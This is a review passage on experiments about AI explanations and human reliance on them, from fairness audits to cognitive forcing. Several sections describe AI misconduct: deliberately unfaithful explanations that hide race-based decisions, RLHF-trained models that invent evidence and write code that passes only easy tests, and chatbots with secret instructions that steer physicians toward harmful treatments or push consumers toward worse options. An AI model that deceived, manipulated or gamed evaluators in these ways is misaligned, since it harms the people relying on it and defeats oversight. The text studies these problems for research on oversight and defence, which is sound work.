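Once someone suspects that a model relies on a cue, they can test the model directly instead of judging whether a coloured image looks suspicious. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this for models that classify text. It first looks for texts that contain the cue but belong to the opposite class. For example, a model might treat exclamation marks as a sign of praise. If it labels harsh reviews with exclamation marks as positive more often than comparable reviews without them, it probably relies on the punctuation, and a developer can act on that result.

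A more recent experiment with people shows how information that seems relevant to a decision can hide a fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates did pass, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

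Eighty-three people recruited online judged eight candidates with the model's help and then rated the model's fairness. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others, and the exam results of three similar candidates. The information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

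The third group followed the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. No one worked out exactly what the model used.

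Grades and class rank are sensible to consider when estimating a candidate's chances, but they mislead someone auditing the model, because displaying them suggests that the model used them. However, of the four fairness ratings, only the one about race differed significantly between groups. Nobody saw an explanation that would have exposed the fault, such as a table of predictions by race and gender, so the experiment can't show whether these people could have audited the model with suitable information.

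### Deciding for profit or for fairness

A supervisor may also have a reason to avoid an explanation that would expose discrimination. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only one borrower, or override it and approve both. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered the design beforehand.

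When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being women or not being white, participants overrode it more often. Whether this improved their decisions depends on the goal, because overriding the AI treated borrowers more equally but earned the lender less than following its recommendation would have.

The effect was moderate. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that these explanations made participants 7.4 percentage points (40.6 percent) more likely to lend equally. This implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent, so roughly three-quarters of people who learned about the discrimination still didn't choose equal lending.

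Chan also randomly assigned participants either a fixed bonus of 50 cents or a bonus of one dollar if the loan was repaid. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and, according to Altiorem, 8.8 points more likely to avoid the explanation.

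Saving time doesn't seem to be the only reason participants avoided the explanation. The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (in the registered design, whether a phone number was odd or even). It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to be purely financial. Chan calls this avoidance wilful ignorance. Someone who suspects that the AI discriminates can follow its profitable advice more comfortably if she doesn't find out for sure.

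Most experiments on explanations would not detect this effect because they show the explanation to every participant. A bank that ran such an experiment might conclude that explanations make its staff fairer, and later find that staff on commission rarely open them.

The explanations could change decisions only because they included race and gender. If a model discriminated without using either, as the mole classifier could, a loan officer might willingly read its explanation and learn nothing about the discrimination.

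### An explanation people should have wanted

People sometimes undervalue explanations even when they have no moral reason to avoid them. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid the loan. The AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", and the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation, a single line naming the main feature behind the label. They then received a free note saying that the applicant had spent the two years in an accredited training programme, and again said how much they would pay for the explanation.

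The note made the explanation more useful because only the explanation could show whether the note mattered. In the AI's training data, a gap usually meant that someone had lost a job. If the gap caused this applicant's label, the note is a good reason to doubt the label; otherwise, the note hardly matters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of applicants labelled "high risk" default, whichever feature caused the label, and that the gap causes half of these labels. Before a participant gets the note, she should predict default whatever the explanation contains, and she will be right 80 percent of the time. Now suppose that only 20 percent default when the gap caused the label but the applicant was really in training. The table shows what the participant should do once she has the note.

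| Main feature behind the label | Chance of default | Best prediction | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 20% | Repaid | 80% |
| Something else | 80% | Defaulted | 80% |
| Unknown (no explanation) | 50% | Either | 50% |

The explanation would not have improved her accuracy before the note, but afterwards it adds 30 points. Yet Chan's participants were willing to pay 25.6 percent less for the explanation after they read the note. Only those who had received a short guide to the two possible cases were willing to pay more, by 23.7 percent. Without the guide, people apparently treated the note as a replacement for the explanation.

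The fall may also have occurred because some people lost interest by the second time they named a price. In *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) planned for everyone to name a price first without the note and then with it. Lost interest can't fully explain the fall, because people with the guide answered in the same order and offered more. But the guide may also have made them think they were supposed to offer more.

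If the result holds outside the laboratory, it matters most for people with subject expertise, who often have information that the model lacks. For example, a nurse may know that a patient's glucose reading came from a faulty meter. She needs the explanation more than a colleague who doesn't know this, because it can show her whether the model relied on that reading, but she may feel that she needs it less.

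### Informing the person affected

A patient who receives a result from an AI model usually wants to know what it means and what to do next. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could write for such patients. It asked 194 graduate students, many of whom had worked as software engineers or data scientists, to explain a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The task took about eight hours. The study examined general explanations for the nurses and volunteers who would use the device, and explanations of individual results for patients.

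All the students had a policy that required clear and accessible explanations, but the researchers judged that 88 percent of the solutions would probably be incomprehensible to people without knowledge of machine learning. One student printed the numerical scores for the top row of pixels in the photograph. The researchers also found that 22 percent of the explanations for patients depended on medical terms such as "neovascularization", the growth of new blood vessels.

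In the first of two experiments, 98 percent of the explanations of individual results included a picture of the eye with some areas highlighted. Many had no description of what the highlighting meant. Developers use such pictures to debug models, and a highlighted area on the black border of a photograph would suggest to them that something had gone wrong. But a patient might reasonably think the highlighted areas were the damaged parts of her eye.

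Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations unsuitable, but they didn't show them to patients or nurses, so they couldn't measure how many people the explanations would have misled. They also acknowledge that their own background may have made them harsher judges. Some patients would probably ignore an explanation they couldn't follow, but others might be impressed by it, like the viewers who thought a robot was intelligent because of its unlabelled numbers.

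One of the better solutions included a summary that told the patient her scan showed a serious condition, described the abnormal blood vessels that could damage her sight, and urged her to see an eye specialist. But even the better solutions contained more than the clinicians who spoke to the researchers preferred, such as instructions for reading the highlighted picture. By the norms of clinical communication, a message should be short and give the result, the next step and someone to contact. A developer couldn't use such a message to find any fault in the model, and an auditor would rightly consider it evasive.

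Telling the students what the explanations were for made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students a policy stating that explanations should help people work with AI, one stating that they should preserve people's dignity, or one stating no purpose. In the second experiment, the researchers graded 70 other students on their compliance with the policy. Compliance improved, and more explanations took account of how people would use the device, but the share of individual explanations that required knowledge of machine learning barely changed (87.7 percent in the first experiment, 85.7 percent in the second). The students seem to have explained what they found interesting or already understood.

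The 2019 review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* found that designers of explanation systems had generally neglected users' goals. Most explanations justified what a system was doing at that moment, though many users may have wanted to know what it would do in the future. The review recommended testing each explanation in a setting that matches its purpose.

### Has anyone changed only the purpose?

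It is hard to tell from these studies how much purpose matters, because most comparisons between purposes also change the task and the participants. The clinicians in Jabbour's study diagnosed patients, while the people in the study by Adebayo and colleagues rated software that recognised dogs. To isolate the effect of purpose, researchers would need to give the same explanations to similar people and change only what they were trying to do.

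Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) came fairly close to testing this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of whether each meal contained more than a certain share of fat. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI rated as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

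People trusted the AI more when it gave examples than when it listed ingredients if they were predicting its answer (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale), but less if they were making their own decisions (3.44 versus 3.68). The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

People trusted explanations based on ingredients more than those based on examples, but the ingredients also misled them more when they were making their own decisions. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people were right 63 percent of the time with examples but only 48 percent with ingredients. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see the mistake by comparing the photographs. In the prediction experiment, the two formats led to almost identical accuracy, so the results did not show that ingredients would be riskier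 in use.

But the two experiments differed in more than purpose. Different people took part in each, and they earned $2 if they predicted and $5 if they decided. People who predicted also saw the true fat content, and the explanations for people who decided included the AI's recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues think that purpose matters because it determines how much attention people give an explanation. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and skip the explanation. The researchers found a hint of this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the examples, like the people in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations. With only 11 people, this could easily be due to chance. If the researchers are right,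 though, a reason to read an explanation carefully would be enough for a supervisor to benefit from it, even with the same goal.

According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, Vasilyeva and colleagues varied the goal more directly in an experiment on human explanations. They asked some participants what had caused organisms to have certain traits, others what the traits were for, and others to sort the organisms into groups. Participants preferred the type of explanation that matched their task. This is good evidence that goals affect which explanations people like, but participants only rated how good the explanations were, so the results don't show whether anyone accepted a false one.

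Chan's loan experiment is the strongest test of the effect of a supervisor's purpose, because incentives were assigned at random and the borrowers and explanations were otherwise comparable. However, the groups differed in the size of their possible bonus as well as their goal. The main result is also about whether people chose to see an explanation, not how reading it affected them. The registered design included participants who always saw the explanation. Comparing how often the two pay groups in that condition overrode the AI would show whether the same explanation affects people differently when they want profit.

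Researchers could use Jabbour's materials to run a similar test for finding faults in a model. They would show clinicians the same X-rays and biased ratings, and give half the clinicians heat maps as well. Within each half, they would randomly ask some clinicians to diagnose the patients and others to decide whether a hospital should keep using the model. Afterwards, everyone would diagnose the same new patients with the model's advice. If heat maps reduced overreliance only among clinicians who had judged the model, the difference would be due to the purpose they were given, because the heat maps would be the same and the clinicians would have been assigned at random.

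## What happens when an explanation is made to persuade?

A company that wants a hospital to buy its model can usually choose among several explanations of it, and has good reason to show the one most likely to win approval. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still leave out the one feature that would have made people reject the model.

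### Matching the outputs without giving the reason

Some tools explain a complicated model by building a simpler one, such as a short list of if-then rules, that gives nearly the same outputs. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful, because two sets of rules can reach the same outputs from different features.

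Suppose a model labels defendants "risky" if they belong to a particular ethnic group. Of 1,000 defendants, 500 live in the north of the city, and 475 of those belong to the group. The other 500 live in the south, where only 25 belong to it. The model's owner publishes a simple explanation that doesn't mention ethnicity, saying that the model labels people risky if they live in the north. This matches the model's labels for 475 people in the north and 475 in the south, so its fidelity is 95 percent. The other 50 cases would show that the model uses ethnicity, since it labels group members in the south risky and northerners outside the group not risky. But when fidelity is averaged over all 1,000 people, those cases look like a small margin of error.

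If everyone in the north belonged to the group and nobody in the south did, the explanation's fidelity would be 100 percent, so nobody could tell it from the model by comparing their outputs for these defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove their basic result with a case like this, in which two features always have the same value and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other.

They also worked out how much fidelity the explainer might have to sacrifice. Call an explanation acceptable if it leaves out the features people object to and includes the ones they expect. Let e be the share of cases in which the best possible explanation disagrees with the model. Let r be the share of outputs that change if someone rebuilds the model, as closely as possible, in an acceptable form, and let a be the extra error from explaining the rebuilt model in an acceptable way. Some acceptable explanation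 will then disagree with the original model in no more than

e + 2r + a

of cases. The r counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the rebuilt one and back again. If e is 1 percent, r is 2 percent and a is half a percent, the explainer can reach a fidelity of at least 94.5 percent without mentioning anything objectionable. The main requirement is a small r, which is likely whenever details such as address and income can together stand in for race.

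### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this on 47 law students, 16 of whom said they knew a lot about bail decisions and the rest at least a little. In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based on how likely the defendants seem to flee or commit another crime. The researchers first showed the students 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

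The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. Its predictions were correct for 83 percent of defendants. They also produced three sets of rules that imitated the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
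|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules made to appeal | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1 percent was probably one student out of 11. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 9.1 percent and 70 or 88 percent, though it could easily explain the gap between 70 and 88. The students had also read a warning that the rules described correlations, not causes.

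The rules matched the model in 97 or 98 percent of cases, so the students who trusted it had a mostly accurate idea of whom it would label risky. But they misunderstood its reasons, which matter in law. They would also have been wrong about how it labeled defendants whose race differed from what their other details suggested.

Subject expertise helped these students as long as they could see the evidence. They knew a bail model shouldn't use race, and nearly all of them rejected the model when they could see that it did. But the researchers had asked them in advance what they would look for, and an explainer who knows what experts check can prepare an explanation that passes those checks. Someone with no views on bail would have been harder to prepare for, but also less likely to object to the model.

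The six remaining students could explore the model with a tool that answered questions, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because these students chose the questions themselves.

### Reasons to believe a false headline

An explanation made to persuade can also be about the world instead of about a model. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's feedback, which was a label of true or false either alone or with a rationale, and could revise their ratings. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written the rationales by completing whichever phrase the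 researchers gave it, "This is true because" or "This is false because".

For both false and true headlines, about 70 percent of the total effect on belief came from the wrong label. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a rationale raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a rationale lowered it by another 0.72. Neither of the rationale's added effects is likely to be due to chance.

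Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive rationales changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotion may be the reason. Another possible reason is their measure, which was how far each rating moved in either direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest rationale but down three after a deceptive one. If people start out mostly right, deceptive rationales could therefore produce larger changes even if they are no more persuasive. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

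Participants who scored high on a reasoning test were about as easy to mislead as anyone else, with or without rationales. They answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people can resist the first answer that comes to mind. Earlier research had found that high scorers were better at recognising false news. With only three questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning ability.

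After reading a deceptive rationale from an AI, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did. Danry and colleagues think these people may have been overconfident. But people rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing rationale may have made them feel well informed.

People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label is right. Suppose an AI labels the headline "City bans bicycles" as true. "The city has banned all two-wheeled vehicles" is a valid explanation, even if it is false. "Many cyclists in the city have had accidents" is invalid because it could be true without any ban.

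This result is mildly hopeful, because a reader can notice a gap in the logic without knowing anything about the city. But checking the logic doesn't protect a reader from a valid argument with a false premise, which takes knowledge of the subject to reject. The result also comes from only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive rationale. The valid and invalid rationales therefore concerned different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe.

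### Does more persuasive wording work?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of rationales rather than their honesty. GPT-4o predicted whether people in census records earned more than a certain amount, or whether students would pass a course. It explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants judged 20 cases each and learned the right answer after each case. A quarter of the participants saw predictions without rationales.

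The researchers had expected that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Instead, people followed it significantly more often only when the rationales were neutral. The increase fell just short of significance with persuasive rationales and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. People also took longest to respond to the extreme versions, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. The exaggerated and manipulative language in these versions may have made readers suspicious. If so, an explainer who wants agreement would do better to sound neutral.

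People followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the increase was at least as large when it was wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition, because the extra right answers and the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out.

Persuasive styles may also have done some harm. About 30 percent of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw predictions alone or with neutral rationales, compared with about 23 percent when the style was persuasive or extreme, though this difference could be due to chance. All the rationales argued for what GPT-4o had predicted, so the experiment tested enthusiastic writing, not deception.

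### Training a model to win approval

A language model's explanations can become persuasive without anyone telling it to persuade. Companies often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This process rewards answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

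Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested two small language models before and after such training. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computing students judged the programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

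| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators didn't appear to be trying less hard, either. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests.

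When arguing about stories, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. An evaluator agreed with one wrong answer because it included invented economic statistics.

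The evaluators could have checked the explanations by looking for such evidence in the story, but they had too little time to do it properly. The stories ran to several thousand words, and at a normal reading speed a person can read only about a fifth of that in the three minutes allowed.

On programming, the evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these but failed harder ones. Training had encouraged roughly this, because it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model's code was also more tangled, which made it harder for people to check by reading.

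These results became well known, but later work has weakened the paper's main claim that ordinary training produces such behaviour without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories very short. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. It therefore couldn't reward correct answers, and a model could improve its score only by making its argument more convincing.

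Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but had stayed at about 50 in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the clearest warning sign, reward rising while accuracy fell, did not recur, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. In the programming experiment, the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

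Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so it is still true that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues had trained. But the evidence that standard training would have the same effect is now much weaker. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval can encourage a model to mislead. Their rerun suggests this happens when neither the model nor the rater can tell what is true, because the model can then only learn to be convincing. When the model can find the right answer and the rater can recognise it, being right is a good way to win approval.

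### One advocate or two

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author defended leaving out the story text by noting that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't read the whole story either. But that experiment was about debate, and its judges had other help.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer researchers assign it, right or wrong. The consultant's purpose is always to persuade, so a judge can't learn much from its confidence. In a debate, each side also has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For example, if one side quotes a sentence out of context, the other can quote the next sentence.

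In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw only the question. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

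That last result seems to contradict the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which more convincing arguments made people worse judges. This may be because the evaluators in that experiment heard only one side. Persuasive skill helps a judge if it is easier to argue well for a true answer than for a false one, and if someone argues for the true one. The quotations probably matter too, because the judge can check them. Without them, a judge who knows nothing about the subject might choose the better speaker.

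Judges usually have no opinion about a story they haven't read, but they may have strong ones about public controversies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy for every type of judge, human or model. Human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, well below the figures for stories. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges correct their first judgments but did not help weaker AI models correct theirs. Experiments with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how people would do.

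Debate also requires a question with only a few clear answers and someone willing to pay for an opponent. Palod and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative, for-and-against explanations, in which one model writes both sides and neither side answers the other. A company that wants its product approved has little reason to provide either a debate or explanations for both sides.

### Physicians and a hidden aim

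A doctor who consults a chatbot is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy, except that she knows the subject well. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 225 physicians from 42 countries consulted an AI about cases in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. All the physicians had expertise in that field. Each used the same model under two secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one to steer them towards harmful options. A panel of experts had decided beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

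| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made a harmful decision (of 225) | 21 | 190 |

Harmful decisions rose by 47 percentage points (plausible range 43 to 51), which is far larger than most effects of explanations. Physicians with more clinical experience were not clearly better protected. Because these physicians were working in their own field and could do well with good advice, this is much stronger evidence against relying on subject expertise than the dermatology experiment was for it.

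The comparison exaggerates the harm in one respect, because the AI in the other condition was helping the physicians. Some of the difference in correct decisions therefore comes from losing that good advice. Without any AI, the physicians might have scored between 25 and 83 percent. The rise in harmful decisions is harder to explain this way, unless physicians often choose harmful options when they work alone.

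The study also can't show how much of the effect came from explanations. No group saw the same harmful recommendations without explanations, and in a conversation, a model can also influence which questions a doctor asks and which findings she considers. Nor do the results show whether laypeople would have done worse, since every participant was an expert. Adding training in AI to medical expertise may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less well when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

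Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Many must have taken the advice for a competent colleague's opinion or, at worst, an ordinary mistake.

People seem no better at noticing misleading advice when the decisions are their own. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people asked an AI about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones.

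Afterwards, between 76 and 87 percent of people said the advisers with a hidden aim were helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. For the neutral adviser, 97.5 percent said so for financial decisions and 87.2 percent for emotional ones. A company's user survey would therefore have shown somewhat lower ratings for the advisers with a hidden aim, but most of their users would still have been satisfied.

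## What makes explanations less misleading, and for whom?

A fall in overreliance is not enough to show that a remedy works. A hospital could stop its doctors from following wrong advice by switching the model off, but they would lose all the right advice too. A good remedy widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, which d-prime measures. Most experiments on remedies don't report d-prime, but several give enough figures to estimate it.

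### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person reason before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose with mixed success. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals who had studied common thinking errors made more accurate diagnoses, and another in which similar training did not reduce medical students' errors.

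Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they first had to click, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

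| | No AI | Ordinary design | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in the ordinary designs. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Together with the last row, these results imply that d-prime rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing therefore seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them warier, but the d-prime estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages.

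The delays and extra clicks raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. With effects of that size, they would improve average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79 percent of the time. With a better model, they would slightly lower average accuracy, though they might still be worthwhile where accepting an error does serious harm.

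The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that making people commit to an answer first works better than the other designs. In the dermatology experiments, the order of advice also did not detectably change final accuracy.

People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction might well choose the wrong one. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, says professionals may put up with such obstacles when the stakes are high, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

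Who benefited is less clear than later summaries suggest. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by almost the same amount in both groups, from 8 to 29 percent among people with a high need for cognition and from 9 to 26 percent among the others. A difference appeared only on a harder measure, which also required the best replacement. On that measure, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2 to 11 percent, while the others improved from 3 to 6 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. People with a high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others showed no significant preference.

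### Later tests of forcing

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the reader to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This makes sense if people could check the explanations, such as the paths drawn in the first study, because a partial explanation leaves out some of what they need to find the error.

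*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

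None of these exercises significantly improved accuracy or reduced overreliance compared with no exercise. The paper recommends the assumptions exercise, which beat the what-if exercise on both measures. But after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the paper reports that the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. Since the two analyses point in opposite directions, there is no good reason yet to adopt it. Participants considered the what-if exercise more helpful, although accuracy before the adjustment was lowest with that exercise.

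In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a simple warning about manipulation worked better than a warning that people had to answer in writing. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without any warning, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. This fell to 53.7 percent when a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them at the moment it detected manipulation. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate at which they followed the recommendations was not detectably lower than with no warning.

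This is good evidence that the brief warning reduced compliance, but not that it improved people's judgment. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so people may have become just as reluctant to follow good ones. The paper also points out that a program that comments on another program's advice also persuades people, so an owner with other aims could use it to steer them.

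Paying people to be right doesn't reliably make them think harder. In one of the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong AI advice reduced people's accuracy about as much with money at stake as without, although it raised their confidence less when money was at stake. Bigger rewards worked better with mazes, where anyone who looked carefully could see that a path crossed a wall. Few people can check their memory of the colour of a team's uniform in a similar way.

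### Pointing to the evidence

If people catch errors only when they have something to check, explanations should direct them to evidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question in the main analysis, a team gave its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence figure and an explanation from each of two agents, and then gave a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. Even someone who always knew which agent to believe would have scored only 77.6 percent.

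Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12 percent more switches from a wrong answer to a right one. In one case, a team switched to the correct answer because a player trusted an agent's citation more. But the citations weren't randomly assigned, and agents may have cited clues more often when the question was easy for them. The figure also covers only switches to right answers, so it doesn't show whether citations also led teams to wrong ones.

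Gor and colleagues compared the features that predicted whether an agent was right with those that predicted whether people chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, both as judged by a language model. More superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, predicted people's choices. Evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked near the top for predicting both.

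That is a good reason to ask for quotations, but it also makes them an obvious thing to fake. A developer who learns that people like quotations can train a model to add them to every answer. A quotation protects readers only if they check that it supports the conclusion.

Explanations also played only a small part in these decisions. One author reviewed the recordings to judge what drove teams' decisions when they revised their answers, and attributed 54.8 percent to agreement between the agents, 35.0 percent to the players' own knowledge and 4.4 percent to an explanation.

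Practice may have helped more. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1 percent of the time early in the tournaments and 75.0 percent later. This is the ability a remedy should improve. However, the questions had a different theme in each round, and teams could choose different agents, so some of the improvement may not have come from learning.

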